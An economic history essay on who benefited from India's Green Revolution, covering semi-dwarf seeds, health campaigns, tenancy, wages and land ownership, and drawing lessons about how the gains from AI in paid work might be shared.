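# Lessons from India's Green Revolution for sharing the gains from AI

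## The new seeds, the health campaigns and the village economy they entered

The Green Revolution was the spread of high-yielding wheat and rice, grown with irrigation and fertiliser, through Asia and Latin America from the 1960s. India planted more of the new seed than any other country outside the Communist bloc. *Development and Spread of High-Yielding Varieties of Wheat and Rice* (Dalrymple 1978), a survey for the US Department of Agriculture, put India's share of the area planted with these varieties in the non-Communist developing world at about 52 percent in 1976/77. Indian wheat output nearly doubled in the six years to 1970-71. In the same decades, public health campaigns were reducing deaths from malaria, smallpox and common childhood diseases in the same villages.

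Economists have argued ever since about who benefited. The debate has recently become relevant to artificial intelligence, which is also quickly raising the output of paid work.

### Why a short plant yields more

A high-yielding variety, or HYV, is a seed bred to turn water and fertiliser into much more grain per hectare than traditional seed. Traditional Indian wheat and rice have tall, thin stems. With plenty of nitrogen, they grow even taller and topple in wind or rain, which agronomists call lodging. Grain on wet ground rots or sprouts, so farmers with tall varieties had little reason to buy fertiliser. Semi-dwarf plants have short, stiff stalks that can hold up heavy heads, and they put more of their growth into grain, so extra fertiliser increases the harvest.

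The dwarfing genes in the new wheat came from Norin 10, a variety barely half a metre tall that Japanese breeders released in 1935. It reached the United States in 1946 and then Mexico, where the American breeder Norman Borlaug ran a wheat programme. According to CIMMYT, the international maize and wheat centre that grew out of that programme, the first attempt to cross the genes into Mexican wheat failed. Later crosses worked and by 1964 had led to Sonora 64 and Lerma Rojo 64, the two varieties India started with. The International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines released its semi-dwarf rice, IR8, in November 1966.

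The new plants also ripened sooner. Unlike many traditional varieties, most of them do not need a certain day length to flower. Dalrymple reported that in the main rice areas of Asia, improved varieties matured in 105 to 135 days in the wet season, 5 to 60 days before traditional ones. Earlier ripening can free a field for another crop. Weltagrarbericht's *East and South Asia and the Pacific (ESAP) Report* credits early-maturing varieties, especially rice, with increasing harvests on the same land from one or two a year to two or three.

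According to Dalrymple, HYVs do not physiologically need more water than local varieties, though people often describe them as thirsty, and they may use less per tonne of grain. They do need a reliable supply. A farmer who has borrowed to buy fertiliser loses that money if the rain fails or the field floods, so the old seed may be the better choice where water is unreliable. The new seed therefore went first to land with canals or wells. At least three-quarters of the high-yielding rice in South and East Asia grew under irrigation, although only about a third of the region's rice land was irrigated. Another tenth of the region's rice land lay under deep water, which calls for a taller plant. Wheat had an easier start because it grows in the dry winter and needs far less water than rice, and because much of India's wheat was already grown on the irrigated plains of the north-west.

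### How India came to adopt the seeds

India had been short of grain since independence in 1947. Partition left about 32 percent of the irrigated land in Pakistan, according to *Technical Change in Agriculture, 1952–2000*, and by the early 1960s the government relied on American wheat sold on easy terms. The monsoon failed in 1965 and 1966. The Reserve Bank of India's *Handbook of Statistics on Indian Economy* (2016) puts the grain harvest at 89.4 million tonnes in 1964-65 and 72.4 million a year later, a fall of 19 percent. The next harvest was hardly better. Grain imports rose to about 10 million tonnes in 1966.

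The imports came with conditions. *Growing Democracy*, Bandyopadhyay's essay defending the Green Revolution, recounts how President Johnson told officials to keep India "on a short leash" while Washington pressed for a devaluation of the rupee and milder criticism of the war in Vietnam. Indian leaders wanted to end that dependence, so they needed a large surplus of grain soon, in a form that the state could buy and ship to the cities.

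M. S. Swaminathan, a geneticist at the Indian Agricultural Research Institute in Delhi, had already asked Borlaug for breeding material, and the seed arrived in the autumn of 1963. In trials the Mexican wheats gave over four tonnes per hectare at several research stations, when the national average was below one. C. Subramaniam, the food and agriculture minister from 1964 to 1967, took up the new wheats despite doubts in the ministry. Two prime ministers, Lal Bahadur Shastri and then Indira Gandhi, approved the seed imports. According to Dalrymple, these came to 250 tonnes for the 1965/66 crop and 18,000 tonnes for the next. Indian breeders meanwhile selected amber-grained varieties from the Mexican material, because buyers disliked red wheat for chapatis.

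The government launched its High-Yielding Varieties Programme in 1966. An earlier scheme had taken fertiliser, credit and advice to selected well-watered districts, with disappointing results, because the tall local varieties could make little use of them. The new programme supplied varieties that could. The state also provided loans, canal water, subsidised fertiliser and cheap electricity for pumps, and it promised to buy the crop at a set price, called the minimum support price. Bandyopadhyay dates this guarantee to 1966–67, at first for wheat alone, with the new Food Corporation of India as the buyer. Officials put most of this effort into areas that already had irrigation, above all Punjab, because those areas would produce grain fastest.

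Farmers adopted the new wheat quickly. Dalrymple counted 3,000 hectares of high-yielding wheat in 1965/66, 540,000 a year later and 14.7 million in 1976/77, but warned that Indian officials included some improved local varieties until 1968/69. The table compares the area under high-yielding varieties (HYVs) with total area and output. The HYV areas come from the Government of India's *Progress of Selected Agricultural Development Programmes* and the other data from RBI. Yield is output divided by area.

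| Crop and year | Total area (million ha) | Area under HYVs (million ha) | Output (million tonnes) | Yield (tonnes per ha) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat, 1964-65 | 13.4 | almost none | 12.3 | 0.91 |
| Wheat, 1970-71 | 18.2 | 6.5 | 23.8 | 1.31 |
| Wheat, 1990-91 | 24.2 | 21.0 | 55.1 | 2.28 |
| Rice, 1964-65 | 36.5 | almost none | 39.3 | 1.08 |
| Rice, 1970-71 | 37.6 | 5.6 | 42.2 | 1.12 |
| Rice, 1990-91 | 42.7 | 27.4 | 74.3 | 1.74 |

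Wheat output rose 94 percent in the six years from 1964-65, which had a good harvest, the last before the droughts. Starting the comparison in 1965-66 would make the new seed look better than it was. Wheat yields rose 43 percent over the six years, and farmers also sowed over a third more land to wheat. Rice yields barely rose before 1971, and most of their increase came later. Output of both crops has kept growing since, reaching 154.0 million tonnes of rice and 120.7 million of wheat in 2025-26, according to RBI's *Handbook of Statistics on Indian Economy* (2026).

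### The people of the village

In principle, the seed is scale-neutral, meaning it is as productive per hectare on a small farm as on a large one. Hazell and Ramasamy (1991), in *The Green Revolution Reconsidered*, a study of rice villages in the North Arcot district of South India, count this among its attractions. A farmer can buy seed and fertiliser by the kilo, but a well costs much the same whether it waters one hectare or five. Households also had very different amounts of land when the seed arrived.

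The state had recently changed some of these differences. Laws of the early 1950s abolished zamindari, the colonial system under which landlords collected the land tax and held rights over cultivators. Bandyopadhyay reports that tenancy fell from 60 to 25 percent within a decade of independence, though part of that fall was on paper, as landlords evicted tenants or let land without a written lease. Many former tenants became owners, but most people who had worked the land only for wages got no land.

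A large landowner in an Indian village might have ten hectares, which would be a small farm in Kansas. The household lives on selling grain, and often on rent and moneylending too. It hires most of its field labour. It can borrow against its land to sink a well or buy a pump, instead of saving through several good years first.

A small owner farms a hectare or two with the family. They eat much of the crop and sell some right after the harvest, when prices are low, because their debts fall due then. In slack weeks a son or daughter may work for wages on a neighbour's land. Most farms in India are still this small. *Unlocking AI's Potential in Agriculture* (Vedamurthy, Patil and colleagues, 2026) reports that 89.4 percent of agricultural households there work less than two hectares.

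Tenants farm someone else's land in return for a fixed rent or a share of the crop, commonly half, and live on what is left. The landlord's power to raise the rent or take the land back limits how much a tenant gains from a better harvest, and a tenant without a written lease has little defence against either.

Landless labourers lived on day wages, paid partly in cash and partly in grain, especially at harvest and threshing. They found work mainly during transplanting, weeding and reaping, and had little in the months between. Because their households bought most of their food, a fall in the price of grain helped them as much as a rise in pay. Bandyopadhyay notes that most farm labourers were Dalits, members of the castes at the bottom of the Hindu hierarchy, and the landowners who hired them usually came from much higher castes.

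Households could belong to more than one of these groups, and every village also had people who lived mainly by other work, such as weaving, shopkeeping or carting. Economists call this non-farm work, meaning paid work or business outside agriculture, including work done in villages. Hazell and Ramasamy's survey put these families in a separate category, alongside small and large rice farms, farmers of other crops and landless workers.

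### The health campaigns

Four health technologies reached these villages over roughly the same period. None of them cost much per person, and none needed a hospital.

Chemists found in 1939 that DDT kills insects. It stays deadly for months on the inside walls of houses, where malaria mosquitoes rest after feeding. India began a national malaria control programme in 1953, based on spraying houses with DDT, and in 1958 changed the goal from control to eradication. Smallpox vaccine dates from the 1790s, but India didn't start a national programme to eradicate the disease until 1962. Health workers found the last case contracted in India in 1975, after two years of tracing outbreaks village by village and vaccinating everyone nearby.

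Vaccines for small children arrived later. Mass vaccination against tuberculosis began around 1950. A broader programme, with vaccines against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus, started in 1978. From 1985 the government added measles vaccine and extended the programme in stages to every district. Oral rehydration, the simplest of the four, is a drink of clean water, sugar and salt. The sugar helps the gut absorb the salt and water that a child with diarrhoea is losing. Doctors in Dhaka showed in 1968 that it could replace most of the intravenous fluid in cholera treatment. In 1971 Dilip Mahalanabis, an Indian doctor, used it to treat thousands of refugees in a camp near the border with what became Bangladesh. Health services adopted it widely from the late 1970s.

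The order of these dates matters economically because it determined when the children who were saved began looking for work. A child saved by malaria control in 1955 was looking for work by about 1970, just as the new wheat was spreading. A child saved by a measles vaccine in 1986 entered a different labour market a generation later.

### The economists' terms

Accounts of who gained often distinguish between labour-using and labour-replacing technologies. A labour-using technology raises the amount of labour employers want at a given wage. A pump that lets a farmer grow a second crop does this, because the second crop also has to be harvested. A labour-replacing technology lowers that amount, as when a combine harvester and its driver do in a morning what a gang of reapers did in a week. A farmer may buy both in the same year, and the effect on nearby labourers then depends on which machine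 changes the demand for labour more.

A scarce factor is an input whose supply can hardly grow in the short run, so its owners collect much of any gain in productivity. In India, the scarce factor was irrigated land. If new seed doubles what an irrigated field can earn, several tenants will bid for the field and its owner can charge more rent. The scarcity could ease, but only over decades. The Government of India put irrigated area at 38.0 million hectares in 1970-71 and 70.8 million in 1990-91.

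Pass-through to wages is the share of a productivity gain that reaches hired workers as higher pay for the same work. If a field earns 1,000 rupees more after the cost of seed and fertiliser, and the hired workers receive 200 rupees more for the same days of work, pass-through is 20 percent. If they instead get extra days at the old rate, their income rises but pass-through is zero.

Surplus labour means workers who could leave farming with little loss of output. If five brothers work a plot that three could manage, two can leave and the harvest will barely fall. Absorption is the movement of surplus labour into other paid work, such as jobs at a brick kiln or a mill. Until the two brothers find such jobs, a farmer who needs help can hire them instead of a labourer who asks for more pay.

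India's wheat fields changed within half a dozen harvests. Tenancy, caste, village credit and the customs that set daily wages changed far more slowly, so the first gains were distributed through these institutions as they already were. The comparison with AI rests on that difference in pace. It mainly concerns AI in paid work of every kind, rather than AI on farms, which Vedamurthy and colleagues found is still mostly limited to pilot projects in India. Who gains when a productive technology arrives faster than institutions change, and does the pattern seen in India hold for AI?

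## The view that the gains reached the rural poor

By the early 1990s a number of economists had concluded that the new seed had mostly not hurt the poor or led large farmers to take over their neighbours' land. Most social scientists who wrote about the seed in the 1970s had expected both, because large farmers had the cash, credit and wells to plant it first and grow richer. Osmani (1993) called the Green Revolution "a friend of the poor after all" in *Growth and Entitlements*, a paper for the United Nations University's economics institute in Helsinki.

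Osmani accepted that a larger harvest does not feed the poor by itself. The economist Amartya Sen had shown that people can starve while markets are full if they cannot obtain food with their land, wages or savings. Sen called this ability to obtain food an entitlement. Osmani thought the early critics were right to reason in much the same way, but he disagreed with them about how the seed affected poor people's land and work.

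### Would small farmers plant the seed?

Farmers had to pay for fertiliser and water months before the harvest. Small farmers had no insurance against a failed crop, and banks preferred to lend to people with more land. The critics concluded that small farmers would be left with the old seed.

Until about the mid-1970s, researchers in South Asia and elsewhere almost always found that small farmers lagged behind larger ones. Nearly all later studies found that small farmers had caught up, and Osmani tried to explain why.

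One reason was that the seed came to look less risky. Small farmers had watched their larger neighbours harvest large crops year after year. Where water was assured, the new seed was also safer, because its yields varied less from year to year than the old seed's. Some economists doubted this because India's total farm output had become more variable after the new seed arrived. Osmani cites a later study by Dhawan, who looked at states separately and found that output had become steadier in nine of the eleven with reliable data.

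Credit grew too. In 1960/61 village credit societies in Punjab lent about as much per hectare as those in India as a whole, and by 1977/78 they lent twice as much. Large farmers took most of the money, but they also had most of the land. Surveys in Punjab in the late 1960s found that loans per acre from the state and the cooperatives hardly differed between large and small farms. Some of the large farmers' loans also reached small farmers. Osmani repeats stories of Punjab landowners who borrowed cheaply from banks and lent the money to their neighbours at a higher rate, keeping part of the gain for themselves. Critics called this exploitation, while Osmani saw a useful service to people whom the banks turned away.

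Subsidies reduced how much farmers had to borrow. The best evidence comes from Bangladesh, where the government at first paid more than half the cost of fertiliser and later over 90 percent of the cost of deep wells. Small farmers there received less credit per acre than large ones, yet they used more fertiliser per acre and irrigated a larger share of their land. In many places they also eventually planted a larger share of it with HYVs. Osmani's explanation is that the new crops needed more labour, and families working their own fields did not need supervisors.

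Osmani thought that without cheap water, cheap fertiliser and more credit, small farmers would not have caught up, and the critics' worst fears would very likely have come true. Many critics had believed that only land reform could help the poor, and he thought they had turned out to be wrong about that.

### Would large farmers buy them out?

Osmani complained that critics often took a widening gap between rich and poor as proof that the poor were getting poorer. Small owners who fell behind their neighbours would lose their land only if something made them sell it.

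In poor villages, people mostly sell land because they need a certain sum in an emergency. Suppose a family needs 6,000 rupees for medical treatment. If land sells for 10,000 rupees a hectare, the family must sell 0.6 hectares, but only 0.3 if the new seed doubles the price. Richer farmers may therefore want more land but end up buying less. A family whose own harvests improve will also have fewer emergencies that force it to sell.

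Shergill's study of 14 villages in one Punjab district supports the argument. Shergill checked the official records of land sales from 1952/53 to 1978/79 against interviews with the buyers and sellers. Sales rose by 7.9 percent a year before 1966/67 and fell by 1.1 percent a year afterwards, although land prices were rising faster than before. Osmani warned that Punjab was unusual, with very wide adoption and slowing population growth, and expected sales elsewhere to grow more slowly rather than fall. The argument also covers only people who own their land, not tenants.

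More recent evidence also suggests that large farms did not absorb small ones. Dwyer (2024), in *Farming on the Margin*, compared Indian districts using a statistical method meant to separate the effect of HYVs from that of other local changes. Where farmers adopted more HYVs, the number of very small farms rose. The number of large farms and the total area of farmland did not change, so the average farm shrank.

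Families may have divided their farms for either of two reasons. Perhaps a plot that once could not support a household now could, so two brothers could split their father's hectare and both stay. Or perhaps they split it because neither had anywhere else to go. Dwyer points to inheritance customs and a land market that works badly. Under those conditions, the people deciding whether to leave farming are those with the smallest plots, and higher yields lead more of them to stay. The seed was therefore better than their other options, which may have been very limited.

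Foster and Rosenzweig, in *Is There Surplus Labor in Rural India?*, found that larger farms in India earn more profit per acre and judged small-scale farming there inefficient. Chandio and Bevis (2026), in *Did the Indian Green Revolution Change the Farm Size–Productivity Relationship?*, reached a more favorable view of small farms. They followed more than 5,000 farm households from 1971 to 1999 and found that, by the end, both small and large farms were more productive than mid-sized ones. But a family with only half a hectare can be poor even if it produces a lot per hectare. The growing number of small farms is good evidence that large farmers did not drive people off the land, but much weaker evidence that those who stayed were doing well.

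Dwyer also simulated the effect on the whole economy and found the opposite. In the simulation, the seed held down the price of food, which prevented an even larger increase in the number of tiny farms.

### Eleven villages in North Arcot

Household incomes are a more direct test, and Hazell and Ramasamy had unusually detailed records of them. North Arcot, in the state of Tamil Nadu, was a poor district where the average farm had 1.2 hectares and about a third of rural households were landless labourers. A team from Cambridge and Madras universities had surveyed 11 villages there in 1973/74, when farmers grew HYVs on only about 13 percent of their rice land. Hazell and Ramasamy's team returned to the same villages in 1982/83, when the share was over 90 percent. Interviewers asked a sample of households every month about their income from crops, wages, business and other sources. Income included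 the food that families grew and ate, and the researchers converted everything to 1973/74 prices.

The second survey fell at the end of a long drought, when the region produced about 40 percent less rice than in 1973/74, so it could not be fairly compared with the first. The team ran another survey in 1983/84 but could afford to cover only five villages, and chose the ones the drought had hit hardest. The table gives average household income in those five villages.

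| Type of household | 1973/74 (rupees) | 1982/83, drought (rupees) | 1983/84 (rupees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rice farms over 1 hectare | 2,764 | 2,809 | 3,268 |
| Rice farms of 1 hectare or less | 1,199 | 1,605 | 2,286 |
| Farms growing other crops | 1,732 | 845 | 2,032 |
| Landless labourers | 935 | 912 | 2,102 |
| Households outside farming | 1,187 | 792 | 1,837 |

Over the decade, the incomes of landless labourers more than doubled, those of small rice farmers nearly doubled and those of large rice farmers rose 18 percent. Small farms' rice yields rose from about 1.8 to 2.8 tonnes per hectare and overtook those of large farms, but 45 percent of the small farmers' extra income came from wages.

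These figures overstate the benefits of the seed. Rainfall was 35 percent below average in 1973/74 and 15 percent above it in 1983/84, so part of the increase came from better rainfall. If the comparison ends in 1982/83 instead, the landless gained nothing. The samples are also very small. The 1973/74 averages for these villages come from 15 small rice farms and five large ones. Most large farmers had already adopted HYVs by 1973/74, so the surveys missed some of their gains.

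Hazell and Ramasamy built a model of the regional economy to correct for the weather, using a detailed account of what each kind of household and business bought from the others. They then estimated incomes in a year of normal rain, with and without the growth in farm output. They estimated that the Green Revolution raised the incomes of farmers and landless labourers by about 30 percent and those of households outside farming by about 20 percent. These estimates depend on the model's assumptions, but they are a better guide than the raw survey figures.

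Hazell and Ramasamy concluded that labourers and small farmers had gained proportionally as much as large farmers. Equal proportional gains can help the poor a great deal while widening the gap in rupees between them and the rich. An extra 30 percent, for example, is 300 rupees for a household with 1,000 and 900 rupees for a household with 3,000.

The households outside farming gained because farmers spent money locally. *Agricultural technology and farm-nonfarm growth linkages* (Haggblade and Hazell, 1989) describes two ways this happens: farmers buy more supplies for production, and they buy more consumer goods. A farmer with a pump needs someone to repair it, and after a good harvest the family may buy new clothes. In the five villages, non-farming households' income from small businesses almost disappeared in the drought, then provided most of the increase in their income by 1983/84,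 as one would expect if their customers were farmers. Osmani cites a Punjab survey by Bhalla and Chadha, which found that rich farmers bought much the same things as poor ones, only more of them. This is evidence against some critics' fear that richer farmers would switch to city goods and ruin village craftsmen.

### Why so many predictions failed

Orr (2012), in *Why were So Many Social Scientists Wrong about the Green Revolution?*, examined the case of neighbouring Bangladesh. By 2000 new varieties covered 64 percent of the country's rice area, and small farmers had planted them on a larger share of their land than big farmers had. Big farms had become fewer and smaller, and their owners had begun renting out more land to sharecroppers. Inequality in income and land had risen, but a smaller share of people lived in poverty.

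Orr first blames the choice of method. Ten of the 14 studies he reviewed covered only a few villages each, and researchers had done most of the country's village studies in just five of its 19 districts. One of the best-known books, *A Quiet Violence* by Hartmann and Boyce, described a landlord who used a new deep well to raise rents and buy up land. Hartmann and Boyce warned that the same was happening in thousands of villages. Five years later, an unpublished survey found no bias towards big farmers in the region's deep wells, except in the district where that village lay.

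Many social scientists also misunderstood why the seed spread slowly in Bangladesh. Much of the country floods too deeply for a short plant, but they blamed landlords and moneylenders. A national survey in 1987 found that flooding, rainfall and salt in the soil affected the seed's spread more than farm size, tenancy or credit did.

Many critics also had in mind Lenin's account of nineteenth-century Russia, in which rich peasants became capitalist farmers and poor ones lost their land, or the enclosure of the English commons. Orr went back to six village studies with figures on who had gained and lost land, and only one fitted that pattern. He adds that the two sides were often arguing about different things. Critics asked whether incomes had become more unequal, while economists at the International Rice Research Institute asked whether small farmers could get the seed. Both sides could be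 right. In one Bangladeshi survey, irrigation raised the farm incomes of big farmers by 34 percent and those of small farmers by 22 percent.

Hazell and Ramasamy also argue that many of the early studies were done too soon, before small farmers had caught up, and ignored what the poor gained from cheaper food. In North Arcot, the inflation-adjusted price farmers got for rice fell 13 percent between 1973/74 and 1983/84.

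Evidence from Bangladesh cannot settle the argument about India, and Orr does not claim that it can. He accepts that the wheat country of north-west India seemed to follow Lenin's model, with evictions, machinery and a new class of capitalist farmers.

### The benefits that did not add up

Michael Lipton and Richard Longhurst, two development economists who accepted most of this view, raised the most awkward objection to it. In a 1989 book, they agreed that the new seed appeared to help small farmers, tenants and labourers when each group was considered separately. Yet at the start of the 1980s, after more than ten years of new seed, there was no sign that mass poverty in South Asia had fallen. They called this the "MV-poverty mystery" (MV stands for modern variety, another name for an HYV). They argued that growth itself had undone the gains, mainly through wages.

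They argued that village wages were already higher than supply and demand would make them, so employers could hire more people without raising pay. Osmani replied that wages in South Asian villages do rise when employers need more labour, even where many people are out of work.

Lipton and Longhurst also argued that cheaper food would not help labourers, because more people would then compete for work and employers could cut pay to match. Osmani answered that this would happen only if large numbers of people were waiting to work until their pay bought more, and the poor cannot afford to wait. Lipton and Longhurst had relied on Papanek's study of Indian wages, which found that pay catches up with food prices within two years. Osmani pointed out that Papanek had measured the effect of general inflation, not of rice becoming cheaper relative to other goods.

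Osmani's own explanation was that the seed had been working against a growing number of people in need of work, at a time when India and Bangladesh were running out of new land to plough. Let *f* be the growth rate of farm output and *p* that of population. When output grows by 1 percent, the demand for labour grows by *d* percent. When population grows by 1 percent, the supply of labour grows by *s* percent. Labourers gain only if demand grows faster than supply, which means that *d* × *f* must be greater than *s* × *p*, or

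*f* / *p* > *s* / *d*.

Osmani put *s*, the growth of labour supply relative to population, above 1, because families whose plots have become too small also start looking for wage work. He put *d*, the growth of labour demand relative to output, well below 1. If *s* were 1.2 and *d* were 0.5, output would have to grow 2.4 times as fast as population before labourers gained anything. Below that rate, food per person could rise for years while labourers grew poorer.

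Lipton and Longhurst argued that the poor in Punjab had gained little even though output there had grown much faster than population. Osmani has a strong reply. One of the studies they cited, by Bardhan, found that farm wages, after inflation, were lower in 1974/75 than in 1964/65. But 1974/75 was a year of severe drought and inflation. Daily pay in Punjab averaged 2.67 rupees from 1961/62 to 1968/69 and 3.39 rupees over the next five years, then dropped to 2.54 in 1974/75. Mundle used the same survey data as Bardhan but counted all of the labourers' income instead of wages alone, and found that they were about 50 percent better off per head than in 1964/65.

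The reply is harder to test for South Asia as a whole, because it compares what happened with what would have happened without the seed. The mystery also depends partly on which years are studied. Hazell and Ramasamy cite Ahluwalia, who found that rural poverty in India fell almost steadily between 1967/68 and 1977/78, whereas Griffin and Ghose had reached the opposite conclusion for 1960/61 to 1973/74. Ahluwalia's period begins just after the droughts of 1965 and 1966, when poverty was probably worse than usual.

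### What this view implies for AI

These economists were not writing about AI, but the most natural inference from their work is that wide access and falling cost matter most. Small farmers caught up once they could afford water and fertiliser as well as seed, and had seen the seed work. If AI follows the same course, a gap between early and late users in the first few years will be a poor predictor of who gains in the end.

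It also follows that a cheap AI tool is not enough if people lack what they need to use it, which on Indian farms may be data. Vedamurthy and colleagues put the potential value of data-based farming in India at nearly $65 billion, but report that small farmers still get a limited share. They argue that poor public data make AI tools less reliable and harder to transfer from one place to another.

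The inference fits people who work for themselves better than people who work for someone else. A small farmer who obtained the seed owned the field and kept the extra grain. A self-employed translator with a cheap AI tool is in a similar position, at least until competitors with the same tool push down the price of a translation. Most people work for someone else, as did the landless labourers of North Arcot, who had no field to plant and gained because other people paid them more for their work.

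## The view that the gains went mainly to owners of land

The labourers of North Arcot could gain from the new seed only if their employers passed on some of the extra money. Around 1970, several writers who knew the Indian countryside well believed that landowners were keeping most of it. They accepted that harvests were growing but thought the growth was worsening existing inequality.

Wolf Ladejinsky, a land expert at the World Bank's office in Delhi, had helped bring about Japan's land reform after the Second World War. In July 1970 he published "Ironies of India's Green Revolution" in *Foreign Affairs*. In January 1971 he told a conference in Canberra that land reform had failed in most of Asia, according to a newspaper report in the World Bank archive file *Ladejinsky, Wolf*. He thought that lawful reform would be almost impossible until peasants began to vote in their own interest.

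In *India's Green Revolution*, Frankel (1971) studied five districts, including Ludhiana in Punjab and Thanjavur in the southern rice country. Frankel argued that faster growth seemed to have widened disparities and sharpened social tensions, and might eventually make the countryside unstable. Violence had already broken out. In December 1968, attackers burned 44 people from Dalit labouring families to death in Kilvenmani, a Thanjavur village where labourers had been demanding better pay. According to *Asian Drama Revisited*, an essay on India's development strategy, the rural violence of 1968 and 1969 occurred in areas that had gained most from the new seed and fertiliser. V. K. R. V. Rao, a senior economic adviser, had wondered whether concentrating these supplies might "increase inter-personal and regional inequalities among our farmers".

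During the 1970s the economists Keith Griffin and Terence Byres developed these worries into a more general theory. Griffin emphasised that large owners could borrow cheaply while small ones paid dearly, so the same seed was a better investment on a large farm. Byres, a Marxist, argued that a seed could be scale-neutral and still favour people with resources, since it needed cash before it produced anything. The critics' argument can be put in four steps:

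1. Good land is scarce, and a minority of families owns most of it.
2. The new seed raises what an irrigated field can earn, and therefore its rent and price.
3. Wages rise less than rents, because the supply of labour can grow much faster than the supply of irrigated land.
4. Owners spend their gains on water, machinery and political influence, which help them to collect more of the next gain.

On this view, landowners could capture most of the gains even if nobody monopolised the seed. A farmer can multiply wheat seed in a single season, so nobody can charge much for it for long, but well-watered land is much harder to expand.

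### What large and small farms earned

Prahladachar's *Income Distribution Effects of Green Revolution in India* (1982) reviewed the early evidence. It is useful partly because Prahladachar thought many of the critics had been hasty but still recorded much evidence in their favour.

Herdt collected results from 28 places in India where farmers grew the new rice. Large farms had higher yields in 17, small farms had higher yields in eight, and there was no difference in three. For wheat, Vyas judged that larger farms generally earned more per hectare, though some studies had different results. Prahladachar warned that most of the rice studies had no statistical tests. They also may not have separated the effect of farm size from the effects of soil, irrigation and fertiliser.

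Before the new seed arrived, small farms in India usually produced more per acre than large ones. C. H. H. Rao found that this advantage was shrinking. In Muzaffarnagar, a wheat district in Uttar Pradesh, the slope of the relationship between farm size and output per acre went from -0.25 in 1955-56 to -0.04 in 1968-69, where zero would mean small farms had no advantage. Bhalla used a survey of 1,772 households across India and found that small farms still produced more per acre between 1968 and 1971, but that output per acre was growing faster on large farms.

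Economists also tried to measure whether farm incomes had become more unequal, and their results conflict. Saini found a marked increase in inequality in Punjab and a small one in Uttar Pradesh. Katar Singh found a decrease in Aligarh, also in Uttar Pradesh, and Raju found a decrease in West Godavari, on the south-east coast. In the four districts Bardhan studied, inequality rose in one, fell in another and showed no clear trend in the other two.

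These studies could not have settled the matter even if they had agreed. They measured only income from farming, though a small farmer's family might earn a large part of its income elsewhere. They also covered only people who had farms, so they would have shown inequality falling if farmers became more equal among themselves while all of them moved further ahead of the landless.

### What hired labourers earned

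The critics' case is stronger when they compare owners with labourers. Mellor calculated how much of the extra output went to hired workers in 17 cases where farmers had switched to the new seed. In 12 of them, the workers received between 5 and 15 percent.

This can happen even while labourers become better off. Suppose a field produces grain worth 1,000 rupees and hired workers receive 200 of that. With the new seed, the crop is worth 1,600 rupees and the workers receive 266. Their earnings have risen by a third, but their share of the crop has fallen from 20 to 17 percent because they received only 11 percent of the extra 600 rupees.

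Rao found much the same pattern in Ferozpur, in Punjab. Farmers spent more on labour per acre when they planted the new wheat and rice, but output rose faster, so labour's share fell. The share going to land itself also fell steeply. The combined share of rent, interest and profit still rose, because owners also earned interest on the money they had put in and profit from running the farm. A landowner who hired workers collected all three.

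In North Arcot, Chinnappa and Silva compared fields of new and old rice and found that wages per hectare were about 33 percent higher with the new rice, while the cultivator's net income was nearly 76 percent higher. An average cultivating household that switched a hectare to the new rice would gain 928 rupees a year. A landless household, with an average income of 836 rupees, would gain 276. This calculation seems to assume that all the landless household's earnings would rise by a third, as wages on the rice fields did, so a household that also earned money in other ways would probably have gained less.

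Chinnappa and Silva attributed the increase mainly to extra hired work at harvest and threshing. The effect on wages was therefore probably small. Prahladachar's explanation is that the supply of labour could grow easily, because the population was rising and workers moved to districts where the new seed was doing well.

However, comparing fields planted with new and old seed may underestimate how much of the gain reached labourers. Labourers can move between farms, so farmers in the same village have to pay roughly the same daily wage whichever seed they plant. If the new seed raises wages throughout the village, a comparison between fields will miss the increase. The household incomes that Hazell and Ramasamy recorded would include it.

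### How owners used their gains

Small farmers soon tried the new high-yielding seed, but at first they could not expand its use as quickly as large farmers. Bhalla found that in 1968-69, 46 percent of large farms with irrigation and 34 percent of small ones grew the new seed. Two years later the figures were 66 and 62 percent. Over the same period, though, large farmers increased the area they planted with it by 63 percent and small farmers by only 13 percent.

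Farmers' reasons for not using fertiliser suggest why. Forty-eight percent of small farmers named lack of credit as a major obstacle, compared with 6 percent of large farmers. Large farmers mostly complained about irrigation, which they could pay for in many places.

Dwyer's results show that owners mostly did not use their gains to buy their neighbours' land, as the early critics had expected them to. Large farmers seem instead to have invested in the land they already had. Batabyal (2025), in *Did the Green Revolution Help Some Farmers More Than Others?*, describes how the farm households that Chandio and Bevis followed changed between 1971 and 1999. As HYVs spread, large farms hired more labour and bought far more machinery and irrigation equipment than mid-sized ones. The smallest farmers kept their land, but in districts with more HYVs, farms of less than one hectare were less likely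 to grow into medium-sized ones.

Landowners gained political influence too. In *Technological Change and Political Turnover*, the political scientist Aditya Dasgupta estimated the new seed's effect on elections using the date it arrived and how well it suited each district. The new crops helped agrarian opposition parties grow and weakened the Congress party, which had dominated Indian politics since independence. Broadstreet's review of this research, *Technological shocks and democratic politics*, explains that a larger surplus gave farmers more reason to organise for subsidies.

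Dasgupta regards farmers' new political influence as a gain for democracy, because they had previously had little say in national politics. *Agrarian and Political Transformation in the Developing World*, a summary of a book Dasgupta is writing, also argues that the new crops weakened landlords' hold over peasants. Both points count against the simplest version of the critics' account, in which the same rural elite becomes stronger. But the new commercial farmers wanted higher crop prices and cheaper inputs, which most benefit families with a lot of grain to sell. Higher grain prices can also hurt labourers who have to buy food.

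### Districts with and without landlords

If ownership determines who gains, the seed should have had different effects in places with different histories of ownership. Districts can be compared because the British used zamindari in only some of them. Elsewhere they collected the land tax from individual cultivators or village bodies.

In 2005 the economists Abhijit Banerjee and Lakshmi Iyer compared 166 districts, adjusting for differences such as soil and rainfall. A district with no landlord areas grew HYVs on about 9 percentage points more of its wheat land and 8 points more of its rice land than one that had been entirely under landlords, and its yields were about 17 percent higher. The two kinds of district used almost the same amount of fertiliser before 1965, but afterwards the district without landlords used nearly 16 kilograms more per hectare. Differences in irrigation, fertiliser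 and HYVs accounted for most of the gap in yields.

India had abolished zamindari before the seed arrived, so the landlords' old legal powers cannot explain this directly. Banerjee and Iyer suggested that people in former landlord areas remembered their landlords as oppressors and found it harder to work with the local elite. They also noted that states with many such areas spent less on development. On this account, old inequality reduced the gains from the seed, which does not show that owners took a larger share of them.

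Iversen, Palmer-Jones and Sen, in *On The Colonial Origins of Agricultural Development in India*, dispute the finding itself. They argue that Banerjee and Iyer misclassified the Central Provinces, a large central region, as landlord territory. The British did make village headmen the owners there from 1863, but officials also mapped every field, and many tenants received rights that protected them from higher rents. When Iversen and colleagues reclassified these districts or left them out, the advantage of areas without landlords largely disappeared.

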